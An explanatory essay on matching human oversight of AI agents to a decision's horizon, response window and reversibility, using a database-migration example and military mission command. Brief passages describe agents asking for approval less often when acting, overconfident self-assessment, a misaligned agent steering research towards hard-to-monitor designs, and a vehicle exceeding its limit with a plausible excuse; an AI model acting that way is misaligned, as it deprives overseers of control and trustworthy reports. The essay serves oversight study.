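# Matching human oversight to the decision horizon of delegated AI tasks

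## What are strategic and tactical decisions, and what is a decision horizon?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a human directing each one. The tools may be a web browser, a code editor, a company's database or a payment account. An agent's output can directly alter a file, send a message or move money, whereas a chatbot's answer changes nothing until somebody acts on it. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on such systems, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat an agent as a language model together with the software that supplies its tools and handles passwords, acting under authority granted by a person or institution. Authority is separate from ability, since a company can give wide permissions to a weak model or none to a strong one.

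Delegating a task grants that authority. People delegate mostly to save time and attention, and they lose much of that saving if they approve every step of a long task. So they have to choose which decisions to keep. A common proposal is that people keep the strategic decisions and leave the tactical ones to the machine. A strategic decision is a choice of goals, or a commitment that constrains many later choices and is hard to undo. A tactical decision is a choice of how to achieve goals that somebody has already set. For example, deciding to open a branch in Spain or sign a ten-year lease there is strategic, while deciding how to word the job advertisements is tactical.

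The definition of a strategic decision has two parts. One concerns the decision's purpose, and the other concerns its consequences, meaning what it rules out later and how much is lost as a result. A decision usually meets both parts or neither, and much of the difficulty with the proposal comes from decisions that meet only one.

### Levels of decision in war and in driving

The terms "strategic" and "tactical" come from military theory. Harvey (2021), in *The Levels of War as Levels of Analysis*, traces them to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who distinguished two levels of war, strategy and tactics. In the 1920s the Red Army officer Aleksandr Svechin proposed an operational level between them, which the US Army did not add to its doctrine until 1982. In current American usage, the strategic level covers objectives and resources for the nation or a whole theatre of war, the operational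 level covers campaigns and major operations, and the tactical level covers battles and engagements.

Harvey teaches officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, and wrote the article because many of them cannot tell the levels apart. Some merge the strategic level with the operational. Others wrongly go by the commander's rank or the unit's size, when under American doctrine the purpose of an action determines its level. An entire army corps worked at the tactical level in the 1991 war against Iraq because it was planning and fighting battles, while even a corporal's action can be strategic. The doctrine is little help with hard cases, and Harvey quotes its statement that there are "no finite limits or boundaries" between the levels.

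Harvey's solution is to fix the scope of each level before looking at any particular action. That probably makes classroom analysis clearer, but it is less helpful to someone who must sort decisions in advance, because the same doctrine warns that tactical actions can have unintended strategic consequences. A rule that sorts by purpose will classify such an action as tactical until the consequences appear. An agent told to "ask me about anything strategic" is in much the same position as Harvey's students, and it has to sort its decisions before it knows how they turn out.

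Researchers on driving use a similar scheme from the Dutch psychologist John Michon. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017) traces it to Michon's inaugural lecture of 1971, though most later work cites a version from 1985. As *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) summarises it, the driver starts with a strategic plan, which is a route and a general choice of speed. The driver breaks the plan down into tactical choices of manoeuvre, and each manoeuvre into movements of the steering wheel and pedals. Michon calls this lowest level "operational", a term the military uses for the middle level. The difference in terms matters little for AI agents, because manoeuvres and pedal movements both serve a destination that somebody has already chosen, so both count as tactical under the definition above.

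Automated cars are about the clearest example of the proposal. In the scheme of *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), the user handles the strategic tasks, either directly or by defining objectives for the automation, and the machine handles all lower-level tasks. This division works partly because a destination is easy to state and the passenger can usually change it during the trip.

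In the driving scheme, a task's level does not depend on how much thought it takes. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* gives the example of navigation, the highest level, which a driver does out of habit on the daily commute but has to reason through in a foreign town. A person who keeps the strategic decisions therefore does not necessarily keep the difficult ones. The protocol for a trial with brain-injured drivers, *Real-life study of the accuracy of tools for assessing fitness to drive* (2025), assigns milliseconds to Michon's operational level, seconds to the tactical level, and minutes or even hours to the strategic level. These figures describe how long the driver has to act. The effects can last much longer, as when a half-second steering error disables somebody for life.

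### Supervisory control and the forms of oversight

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a human sets goals and limits, monitors a machine that does the detailed work, and intervenes when needed. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare it to an office. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the supervisor. How closely the supervisor has to be involved depends on how intelligent the staff are.

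Their report breaks the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Feedback runs through the cycle at different speeds. While monitoring, the supervisor makes small adjustments at very short intervals. An intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons reach the next plan after an even longer one. In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds a sixth function, diagnosing a problem, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis deserves its own place because a person who sees that something is wrong may still need an hour to find out what.

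One example in the 1984 report does not fit well with the idea that people keep the important decisions. In a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the main response to an extreme fault, such as inserting boron rods or injecting coolant at high pressure. The operators do the follow-up and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves. The more serious decision is automated, presumably because it cannot wait for a person. Sheridan and Hennessy had no general rule for such cases, saying only that guidelines on which decisions suit which level of control would be useful.

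A supervisor can control an agent by approving each action before the agent takes it, by watching the agent work and stepping in to stop it if needed, or by reviewing the work afterwards. Many real arrangements combine these methods.

When an agent needs approval, it waits, so the person can take as long as they like to decide. But waiting delays the work, and each request takes the person's attention. Zhu and Cai note that confirming every action can eliminate the value of delegating. Sheridan and Hennessy similarly observed that distrustful operators spend so much time checking low-level functions that past some point they would rather do the job themselves. An agent can also ask for approval too late, after it has in effect made the choice. For example, it might spend three days writing code that works with only one supplier's product and then ask permission to sign with that supplier.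 The person can still refuse, but would lose three days of work by doing so.

Monitoring does not delay the agent, so it protects only against actions that unfold slowly enough for a person to notice a problem, diagnose it and act while stopping the agent still helps. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. One reason it is not proof is that a person may be unable to press it in time.

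Review takes the least attention while the work is going on. It lets the company correct mistakes that can still be undone, and it can improve the next task, but it can't reverse a permanent loss. It also depends on evidence other than the agent's own account. To check whether all the customer records arrived, for example, a reviewer should count them in the new database, which is much stronger evidence than the agent's report.

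### Horizon, window and length

How well each form of oversight works depends on three quantities that people often confuse when they call decisions "long-term" or tasks "long".

The decision horizon is how far ahead a decision commits the people it affects. The response window is how long a human has to step in before a decision takes effect or becomes irreversible. The length of the task is how long the agent works on it.

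Deleting a database shows how far these can diverge. The command takes about a second, so the response window is about a second, but the loss may affect a firm for years. An agent might spend two weeks sorting a company's photographs into folders, yet if the result is poor, the company can discard the folders and lose only time. A five-year contract with a 60-day right of cancellation has a long horizon and an ample response window, although an agent can sign it in a minute. In none of these cases could a supervisor judge from the length of the task how much harm a single step could do.

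A firm can partly control its response window. If it keeps a backup for 90 days, it has 90 days to reverse a deletion. The decision horizon is harder to shorten because it depends on what other people build on the decision.

Another measure, the time horizon, has a confusingly similar name. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. It therefore measures difficulty and not, as Zhu and Cai also stress, how long anyone can safely leave an agent unattended.

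### An example: two weeks moving customer records

Suppose a company services heating boilers and keeps the records of 300,000 customers in an ageing database on its own server. A manager asks an agent to move the records to a new database hosted by an outside vendor, keep the business running and then retire the old system. The agent has two weeks, a budget of $10,000, and permission to write code, open accounts with vendors and change both databases.

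The agent will make thousands of small choices. The table lists eight of its decisions, with rough values that would differ between companies. Reversibility is how much of the earlier state the company could restore, and at what cost.

| Decision | Decision horizon | Response window | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of vendor | Three to five years | Days, up to the signing of the contract | Costly: a second migration |
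| Which old records to leave behind | Indefinite | Until the deletion of the old copy | Complete before that deletion, none after it |
| Layout of a record (one per person, or one per household) | As long as the company uses the database | About two weeks, then closing gradually | Harder with every program that relies on the layout |
| Order in which to copy the records | Days | Hours to days | Easy |
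| Edits to the conversion code | Usually hours | Until the code runs on the real records | Easy for the code, harder for records it has altered |
| Renting extra servers for tests | Hours to days | Minutes to hours | The rental can stop at once; the money is gone |
| Moment at which staff switch to the new database | Weeks | Several hours | Easy at first, harder as new bookings pile up |
| Deletion of the old copy | Years | About a second | None without a backup |

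The choice of vendor is strategic and the order of copying is tactical by any definition of those terms. The proposal works as its supporters intend for these two decisions.

Deleting the old copy is tactical in purpose, since it is routine cleanup at the end of a plan the manager has already approved. But it is also strategic, because its consequences are among the most serious of any decision in the table. After the deletion, the company can no longer recover records the agent left behind or repair records the agent converted wrongly, so several other decisions become irreversible too.

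The layout of a record is also both tactical and strategic, but this is harder to spot. It sounds like a technicality, so a manager might well approve it without much thought. But if the agent stores one record per household, and the company's booking and billing programs come to depend on that, separating a divorced couple's service history five years later will be expensive.

Deciding which records to leave behind is difficult for a different reason. A tactical decision serves goals that somebody has already set, but here nobody has set them. The manager never said whether the company wants ten-year-old repair histories or has a legal duty to keep them. The agent has to set the missing goal itself or go back and ask, and it may see the decision as routine data cleaning.

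The label "code edit" covers changes that matter for very different lengths of time. Nearly all of them matter only for an afternoon. But one line might merge any two customers who share an email address, turning a father and son into a single customer with two boilers. That line looks like the edits around it and takes no longer to write, but once the old copy of the records is deleted, the company may have no way to tell the two customers apart.

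Irreversibility alone is a poor test. Money spent renting servers can't be recovered, but no sensible manager wants to hear about each $20 rental. Forty such rentals, though, could use up the funds for the final round of testing, even though none of them was a decision to skip it. The switch to the new database becomes harder to reverse over time. On the first morning, the staff can go back to the old system with little trouble. After three weeks, the old system lacks every booking taken since the switch, so a choice of timing has become a commitment without anyone making a further decision.

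## Why should people keep the strategic decisions, and how else could the work be divided?

Many people who work with agents already keep the planning and delegate the rest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions. This division may be common without being good, however, and each of the four usual arguments for it depends on an assumption that sometimes fails.

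### Four arguments for keeping strategy with people

The most practical argument is that human attention is scarce. In the Anthropic sessions, each instruction led to about ten actions. Few users would want to approve all ten, and in a large organisation they could not. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, of which people review about 50. If people can review so little, they should spend their time on the few decisions that shape the rest.

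This works if the important decisions are few and easy to recognise. In the boiler company's migration, a manager who looks only at strategy would never see the line of code that merges customers who share an email address. Scarce attention can also become a reason to delegate strategy. If a project takes 90 days of execution and 10 of human deliberation, and agents make the execution ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and deliberation fills more than half of them. Anyone who wants to save more time will then try to shorten the deliberation. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect competition to push AI companies this way, although people there still set the overall direction and make the major go/no-go decisions. So scarce attention is a reason to keep strategy with people only if their deliberation is worth the delay.

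A person's decision may be worth waiting for because people know their own goals better than an agent does. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, leaves the choice of what to watch tonight with the person, since people often form such preferences while choosing. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero likewise want a person to specify the values in subjective tasks such as designing a logo.

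But people do not always know their goals before the work starts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research leader whose AI secretary declines meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, however, a disproportionate share of the refusals falls on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader realizes only from this pattern that supervising students should have come first.

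People can also know what they want without being able to direct the work well. In Anthropic's data, sessions by novices at a task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate expertise, after adjusting for the kind and value of the work. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so part of the gap may reflect how people write. Still, the argument for leaving decisions to people is much stronger for choosing goals than for making costly commitments. The boiler company's manager is the right person to say whether old repair histories matter, but may know less than the agent about database vendors.

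Accountability may not require people to make the riskiest decisions themselves. If customer records vanish, somebody has to answer to the customers, but Baum and colleagues argue that people can answer for decisions they did not make. In their view, someone who deploys an agent has a duty to guard against certain harms, much as a driver has a duty to guard against collisions. Because that person had a chance to take precautions, they owe an explanation when such a harm occurs, even if they could not have foreseen it and did nothing wrong. They deserve no blame if they have a good justification or excuse. On this account, the manager remains answerable for the agent's decisions.

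Keeping a decision does not guarantee accountability either. Pistillo and colleagues quote an AI company's warning that its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Similarly, a manager who approves a vendor contract without fully understanding it can't explain what they signed.

The last argument is that errors of direction do more harm than errors of execution, because later work builds on them. If the company picks the wrong vendor, all 300,000 records end up in the wrong place even if they are copied perfectly. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers may find misalignment, meaning a conflict between an agent's aims and its developers', harder to detect in high-level decisions than in narrow tasks. For example, an agent in charge of an AI company's research could steer it towards designs that people will find hard to monitor.

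This assumes that errors of execution stay small and separate. Baum and colleagues give a counterexample in which the same AI secretary forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents. It has a local reason for each email, but together the emails spread confidential work far more widely than the research leader would allow. Even where direction does matter most, the harm an error can do is a reason to give the decision to whoever makes the fewest errors, which need not be a person. Of the four arguments, the one about ends seems most likely to hold as AI improves, since the person's wishes determine what counts as success.

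### Dividing by reversibility, checks or doubt

Other rules for dividing the work don't depend on whether a decision is strategic. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind want stricter controls on actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, than on drafting that email. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, calls reversibility the most important limit on automation because an error that can be undone is only a cost. It also compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review takes ten minutes and the decision must be made in ten seconds, nobody can approve each action, so the company must either automate without approval or not automate.

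An agent has to be able to apply such a rule. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature. In one pair, a file is either moved to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or permanently deleted. The models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model, though some pairs also differed in other ways. But all ten stopped to ask less often when they had to carry out the task with tools than when they only judged a proposed action. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

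People found the boundary difficult too. Pochampally's three annotators agreed unanimously on only 79 of 156 scenarios. But three of the models were at least 97% accurate when Pochampally tested them on cases with explicit rules. A company that wants to divide work by reversibility should therefore list the actions that need approval rather than rely on the agent to recognise them.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose giving an agent a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If there isn't, the delegator splits the task into smaller pieces until each one can be verified by an available check, such as an automated test. This works very well for copying records but less well for ensuring that the work serves its purpose, because every piece can pass while the whole is wrong. Tests could confirm that all the selected records arrived in the right format without showing whether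 the agent selected the records the company needs.

Alternatively, an agent could act when it is confident and ask when it is in doubt. Doubt matters more before some actions than others. As *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out, a little uncertainty may be acceptable before a reversible action and unacceptable before an irreversible one. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a formula. The agent may take an action $a$ without asking if

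$$\Pr(a \text{ is authorised}) \ge \alpha(R(a)).$$

Here $R(a)$ is the severity of the action, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. "Authorised" means the action satisfies the task's meaning, the evidence required, the procedure and the institution's rules. The boiler company might require 70% confidence for renaming a test folder and 99.9% for deleting the old database.

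Those percentages are useful only if the agent's confidence reflects its chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second agent running the same model how likely the finished work was to be correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77%, but the agent had succeeded on only 22% of the tasks. The figures were 73% and 35% with GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% with Claude Opus 4.5. Confidence usually fell during the work, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence fell would therefore often interrupt people unnecessarily.

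Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points but left a large gap. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports overconfidence in GPT-5.1 on all five of its benchmarks. Newer models may be less overconfident, but a company should test this before it relies on a threshold.

An agent's questions may be more useful than its estimates of its chance of success. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. A question such as "Do you need the repair histories from before 2016?" helps the manager even if the agent can't estimate its chance of success.

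### Ruling out full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes an upper limit on what people hand over. It ranks systems by how much control passes to the software. At the lowest level, a model only processes text for a program that people control. At successive levels above that, it chooses between branches of the program, chooses tools and their inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it creates and runs new code, and the system is in control.

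Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks grow with each level of autonomy, partly because operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers want full autonomy, for reasons such as understanding human intelligence better, and that others hope highly capable AI will help with climate change and hunger. But they argue that people should keep some control over even the most capable AI, and they see no clear benefit in giving up that control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position, and other proposals would bar AI from long-range planning in particular.

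How much this rules out depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but in their ranking they mention only creating and executing new code. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents now write over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, so taking the ranking literally would rule out much routine work. The narrower definition is more sensible and permits that work if somebody sets constraints first, but it doesn't specify which decisions the constraints should reserve for people.

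### AI as the strategist

*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) considers having an AI set a firm's strategy and human managers carry it out, the reverse of the common proposal. Gans, an economist, builds on Eric Van den Steen's definition of strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides the other choices.

In Gans's model, a firm faces several linked decisions, such as which markets to enter and what its stores should look like. A decision earns money if it is right in itself, and two decisions earn more if they fit together. Each decision has its own manager. A strategist investigates one decision, then either imposes their view by formal authority (control) or announces it and lets the manager choose (influence).

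Let $s$ be the probability that the strategist is right, $m$ the probability that the manager is right, and $r$ the probability that the manager follows the strategist's advice. If the strategist controls the decision, it is right with probability $s$. If the strategist only influences it, the probability is $rs + (1-r)m$. Control therefore improves the chance of a right decision by $(1-r)(s-m)$, which shrinks as the manager becomes more likely to follow advice.

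Gans expects managers to follow an AI's advice more readily where there is plenty of data to support it, so the AI needs formal authority least where it is most capable. In an example about supply chains, the AI is right 90% of the time and the manager 80%, and the manager follows the AI's advice 85% of the time. Giving the AI control raises the chance of a right decision only from 88.5% to 90%. In an example about entering a new market, where data are thin, the AI is right 70% of the time and the manager 60%, and the manager follows the advice 40% of the time. Giving the AI control then raises the chance of a right decision from 64% to 70%.

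Control can also make decisions fit together. A strategist who knows less about store design than the manager does can still insist that the stores suit the chosen market.

Gans concludes that where judgement matters most, people should set strategy with advice from AI. Where data are rich, the AI would guide managers through advice, while people keep formal control for accountability. In intermediate cases, the AI would have formal authority under human oversight.

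Gans calls the paper a thought experiment, and presumes that AI is better with data and people with judgement. Two other assumptions are more worrying for anyone delegating to a real agent. The AI in the model tries to maximise the firm's earnings, so the model rules out the risk that Pistillo and colleagues fear, of an AI steering research for its own purposes. The model also doesn't distinguish a manager who finds the advice convincing from one who has stopped checking it. If a company's managers accept 95% of an AI's advice, the company can't tell from that figure whether they still decide anything.

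### Giving reasons and limits in advance

Baum and colleagues focus on what a person, whom they call the principal, should do before the agent starts. The principal writes an agenda that sets out the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles the matter, and when it must hand a decision back. For the AI secretary, the agenda might forbid forwarding unpublished manuscripts, explain that students depend on the research leader's supervision, and require the secretary to ask before declining a second request from the same student. The agent works within the agenda, and the principal later inspects the pattern of its actions and revises the agenda.

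The agenda includes reasons because nobody can list every exception to a rule. For example, a permission to turn down journalists should not apply to a journalist who is a long-standing collaborator. An agent that knows why the permission exists is more likely to notice this.

This resembles ordinary management, in which a boss sets goals and assesses results, but Baum and colleagues find human management an imperfect model. Human subordinates learn unstated expectations through training and from the organisation, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters and correct misunderstandings. None of this is reliable with an agent, so the principal has to write down much that a colleague would already know. Economic theories of delegation also fit poorly, because they assume that the subordinate has separate interests and that the principal can use incentives to motivate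 them. An agent may instead have acquired tendencies that depart from the agenda.

An agent that can read the company's files and explain very well why a rule matters may still act badly. Pochampally's models, for example, asked less often when acting than when judging.

The approach takes a lot of the principal's time, and Baum and colleagues concede that written agendas and regular inspections can end up being done only for show. An agenda also has no effect unless training, permissions and monitoring make the agent follow it. Where these measures cannot do so, Baum and colleagues would postpone high-risk uses. Their account is philosophical, so it offers no evidence that busy managers would keep up the inspections.

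### One decision under each rule

The rules conflict on the layout of a record in the boiler company's new database. The agent must choose between one record per person and one per household, and the choice will be easy to change for about two weeks.

| Rule | Who chooses the layout? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| People keep strategy, judged by purpose | The agent | The layout is a means to a migration the manager has approved |
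| People keep strategy, judged by consequences | The manager | Booking and billing will depend on it for years |
| Reversibility and stakes | The agent at first, the manager before other programs rely on it | The cost of a change rises after two weeks |
| Checkability | The agent does the conversion, the manager judges suitability | Tests can show that records fit the layout, but not that it suits the business |
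| The agent's uncertainty | Probably the agent | It may see nothing to doubt |
| No full autonomy | Either | The agent works within limits the company has set |
| AI as strategist | The agent recommends, the manager has the final say | The existing records provide plenty of data |
| Reasons and limits in advance | The agent, if the agenda covers the point | The manager may have written that service histories must follow individuals |

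The agent's uncertainty is the weakest guide here, because an agent that has never considered that couples may divorce has no reason to hesitate over household records. Reversibility is a better guide if somebody notices when the two weeks end. The end is easy to miss because writing the first program that relies on the layout looks like ordinary execution.

The company could avoid most of the disagreement by making the choice easier to undo. If it stores one record per person and links the members of each household, it can group the records by household at any time and separate them again after a divorce.

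## How do armed forces separate command from execution, and does this work with machines?

Armies had to delegate long tasks well before software existed. A general often can't see what is happening at the front, or reach the officer who can. Western armed forces deal with this through mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and they choose how. Mission command resembles the written agenda that Baum and colleagues recommend for AI agents, but armies developed it for people who had trained together.

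### Intent, mission orders and initiative

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. The reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, promoted *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. He thought that no plan could be relied on beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and that a commander who kept intervening would take over other people's work and end up with more than he could do. German regulations adopted the method in 1888.

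In the current American version, the commander writes a statement of intent that gives the operation's purpose and desired end state. It should be at most a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember, because they may need it when the plan has failed and they can't reach anyone. A mission order adds tasks, resources and essential coordination but leaves the method to the subordinate. Disciplined initiative means using one's own judgement, within the intent, when the orders no longer fit the situation.

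The manual's example is a letter that Ulysses Grant sent to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and do as much damage as possible to the enemy's resources. He left the plan to Sherman but asked to see it early. Six days later Sherman wrote back with a plan that would keep Johnston too busy to send troops elsewhere. The reply let Grant check that Sherman had understood him while he could still correct a misunderstanding with another letter.

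The boiler company's manager could use this method. The instruction to move the customer records and retire the old system gives tasks but no purpose. If the manager added that engineers must be able to see a boiler's full history before a visit, the agent would have a reason to keep the old repair records. The manager could then check whether the agent's written plan included keeping them.

How much freedom a subordinate gets depends on more than the level of the decision. The Army tells commanders to consider the risk, the unit's training, the legal ambiguity and how closely units must coordinate. An air assault needs tight control because many units have to coordinate their actions, whereas a pursuit leaves more room for initiative. Commanders can delegate authority, but they remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

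The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) divides the work into "centralized command, distributed control, decentralized execution". One air commander sets priorities for the whole theatre of war, since aircraft can affect any part of it. Commanders at dispersed bases plan and coordinate, so that they can carry on if the enemy cuts communications. The people closest to the fighting make the tactical decisions. In the 1991 Gulf War, a wing based in Turkey received three broad tasks: attack Iraq's northern air bases, tie down troops near the Turkish border, and attack nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. The wing's commander planned 50 to 60 combat sorties a day, while higher headquarters kept the right to order particular missions.

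The Air Force excludes nuclear operations and some cyber and space operations from mission command, because acting on initiative leads to mistakes and these operations require uniformity. So even an organisation committed to delegation withholds it where a mistake could be catastrophic.

### From meaningful human control to meaningful human command

Debates about autonomous weapons have mostly used a different standard, "meaningful human control". The term has no agreed definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws four common elements from earlier work. Operators need enough training and information to make informed decisions. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to do so. Testing must have shown that the system is predictable and reliable. Somebody must be accountable for the system from design to retirement.

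Hepworth and colleagues think this standard fits war badly. An enemy can jam the link an operator needs to intervene, and waiting for the operator sacrifices the speed that was a reason to use the machine. They instead propose "meaningful human command", in which a human commander states an intent and limits, and the machine acts within them without constant supervision. S. K. Devitt had used the phrase in 2023 for a related idea, in which a commander sets out permitted actions in advance, much as a patient records wishes about future medical care.

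The change moves much of the human judgement to before the mission. Someone still has to decide whether the machine is fit for the task and whether the limits are right. They can do so without an enemy rushing them, but they have to foresee what the machine will encounter.

### Which principles can a machine meet?

The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, R. J. Bunker assessed whether machines could meet them. Hepworth and colleagues reassessed six of the seven and reached a different conclusion on four.

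| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

Competence is the easiest principle of mission command to apply to machines, since testers can measure how well a machine does a defined task. Risk acceptance needs more care because people bear the consequences. A machine can estimate risks and act on the estimates, but a human has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Mission orders suit machines when the task is narrow, because a broad mission implies many unlisted tasks that a human officer would infer from training.

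Hepworth and colleagues rely on a fictional story to illustrate intent and initiative. A commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital in a self-driving vehicle and orders it to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle must report back with a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves after learning of it.

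The story illustrates well what disciplined initiative would look like in a machine, but it is not evidence that a machine can show such initiative, because the authors decided what the vehicle understood and how the trip ended. They also chose an easy case, in which the purpose was clear and waiting would have endangered the soldier. A vehicle that had misjudged the commander's priorities might also have exceeded its limit and sent back a plausible reason.

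The most serious objection is that mission command depends on relationships machines don't have. Soldiers build mutual trust through shared experience. Subordinates use their initiative more readily when they believe the commander will support them if things go badly. They can also work from a short order because they share a doctrine, a professional language and years of training with the person who wrote it.

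Hepworth and colleagues concede that a machine cannot trust its commander, but argue that delegation requires only that the commander be confident the machine will perform reliably within defined bounds, under human oversight. They also argue that a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent, even if it doesn't understand these as a person does.

The reply about trust is fairly convincing. Subordinates need their commander's support partly because they fear that blame will damage their careers, and this doesn't apply to a vehicle. The reply about understanding is weaker. Hepworth and colleagues themselves point out that existing studies measure only how well humans understand machines, and that nobody has defined or measured the machine's understanding in this setting. A commander who can't check that understanding directly has to infer it from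 how the machine behaves in tests.

### When the levels collapse

Mission command assumes that seniors can deal with large matters while juniors deal with small ones. In 1999 General Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, described a situation in which this assumption fails. Marines might hand out aid, keep hostile groups apart and fight a battle within a few city blocks, in front of television cameras. A corporal's decision there could affect the outcome of the whole operation. Krulak called this person the "strategic corporal", and wanted the Marines to prepare junior leaders for such decisions rather than take the decisions away from them.

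The U.S. Air Force similarly worries that subordinates may accept a risk whose strategic consequences they can't see from their level. It expects commanders to explain what counts as a risk at their own level. The same advice applies to AI agents, but a company may run many copies of one agent. Unlike a single corporal, those copies could make the same bad decision in hundreds of places on the same day.

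Senior leaders can also erase the separation between levels when good communications let them direct details. In Operation Linebacker II, the American bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command in Omaha, Nebraska, planned most of the B-52 missions. It sent successive formations towards Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude, and fixed how steeply they should bank after releasing their bombs. The crews knew the orders were contributing to their losses, but headquarters would not take their advice. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 of the bombers. Strategic Air Command had designed its procedures for nuclear war, where strict obedience is essential, and failed to adapt them.

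Decisions kept at the top can also come too late. In March 1994 Bosnian Serb artillery fired on French soldiers of the UN force near Bihac. NATO aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help, but the UN's special representative spent several hours deciding whether to let them attack, while seeking a political solution. Many French soldiers were injured in the meantime, and the mission never took place. The Air Force treats this as a case of authority held too high, though the representative had a reason to want the decision, since an air strike could have affected the political talks. A decision that can have strategic consequences but must be made within minutes should be settled beforehand, by agreeing on the conditions in which the aircraft may attack.

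Armed forces often fail to follow their own doctrine on delegating execution. The Air Force admits that its operations in recent decades have been centralised at every level, despite its stated preference. In an article published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis, General Townsend said that many in the Army find mission command "confusing or insincere". AI could make this problem better or worse. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that AI can condense battlefield information while preserving the autonomy of front-line commanders. But the same summaries would give a distant headquarters more detail it could use to interfere.

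### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that detects and classifies incoming threats and can engage them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

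The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but it did not face one. In 30 days it engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

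This ratio makes even a rare error serious. A system that mistakes one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile will make about two such mistakes over 41,000 flights. According to Hawley, American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in all, so two mistakes made up 18% of their engagements.

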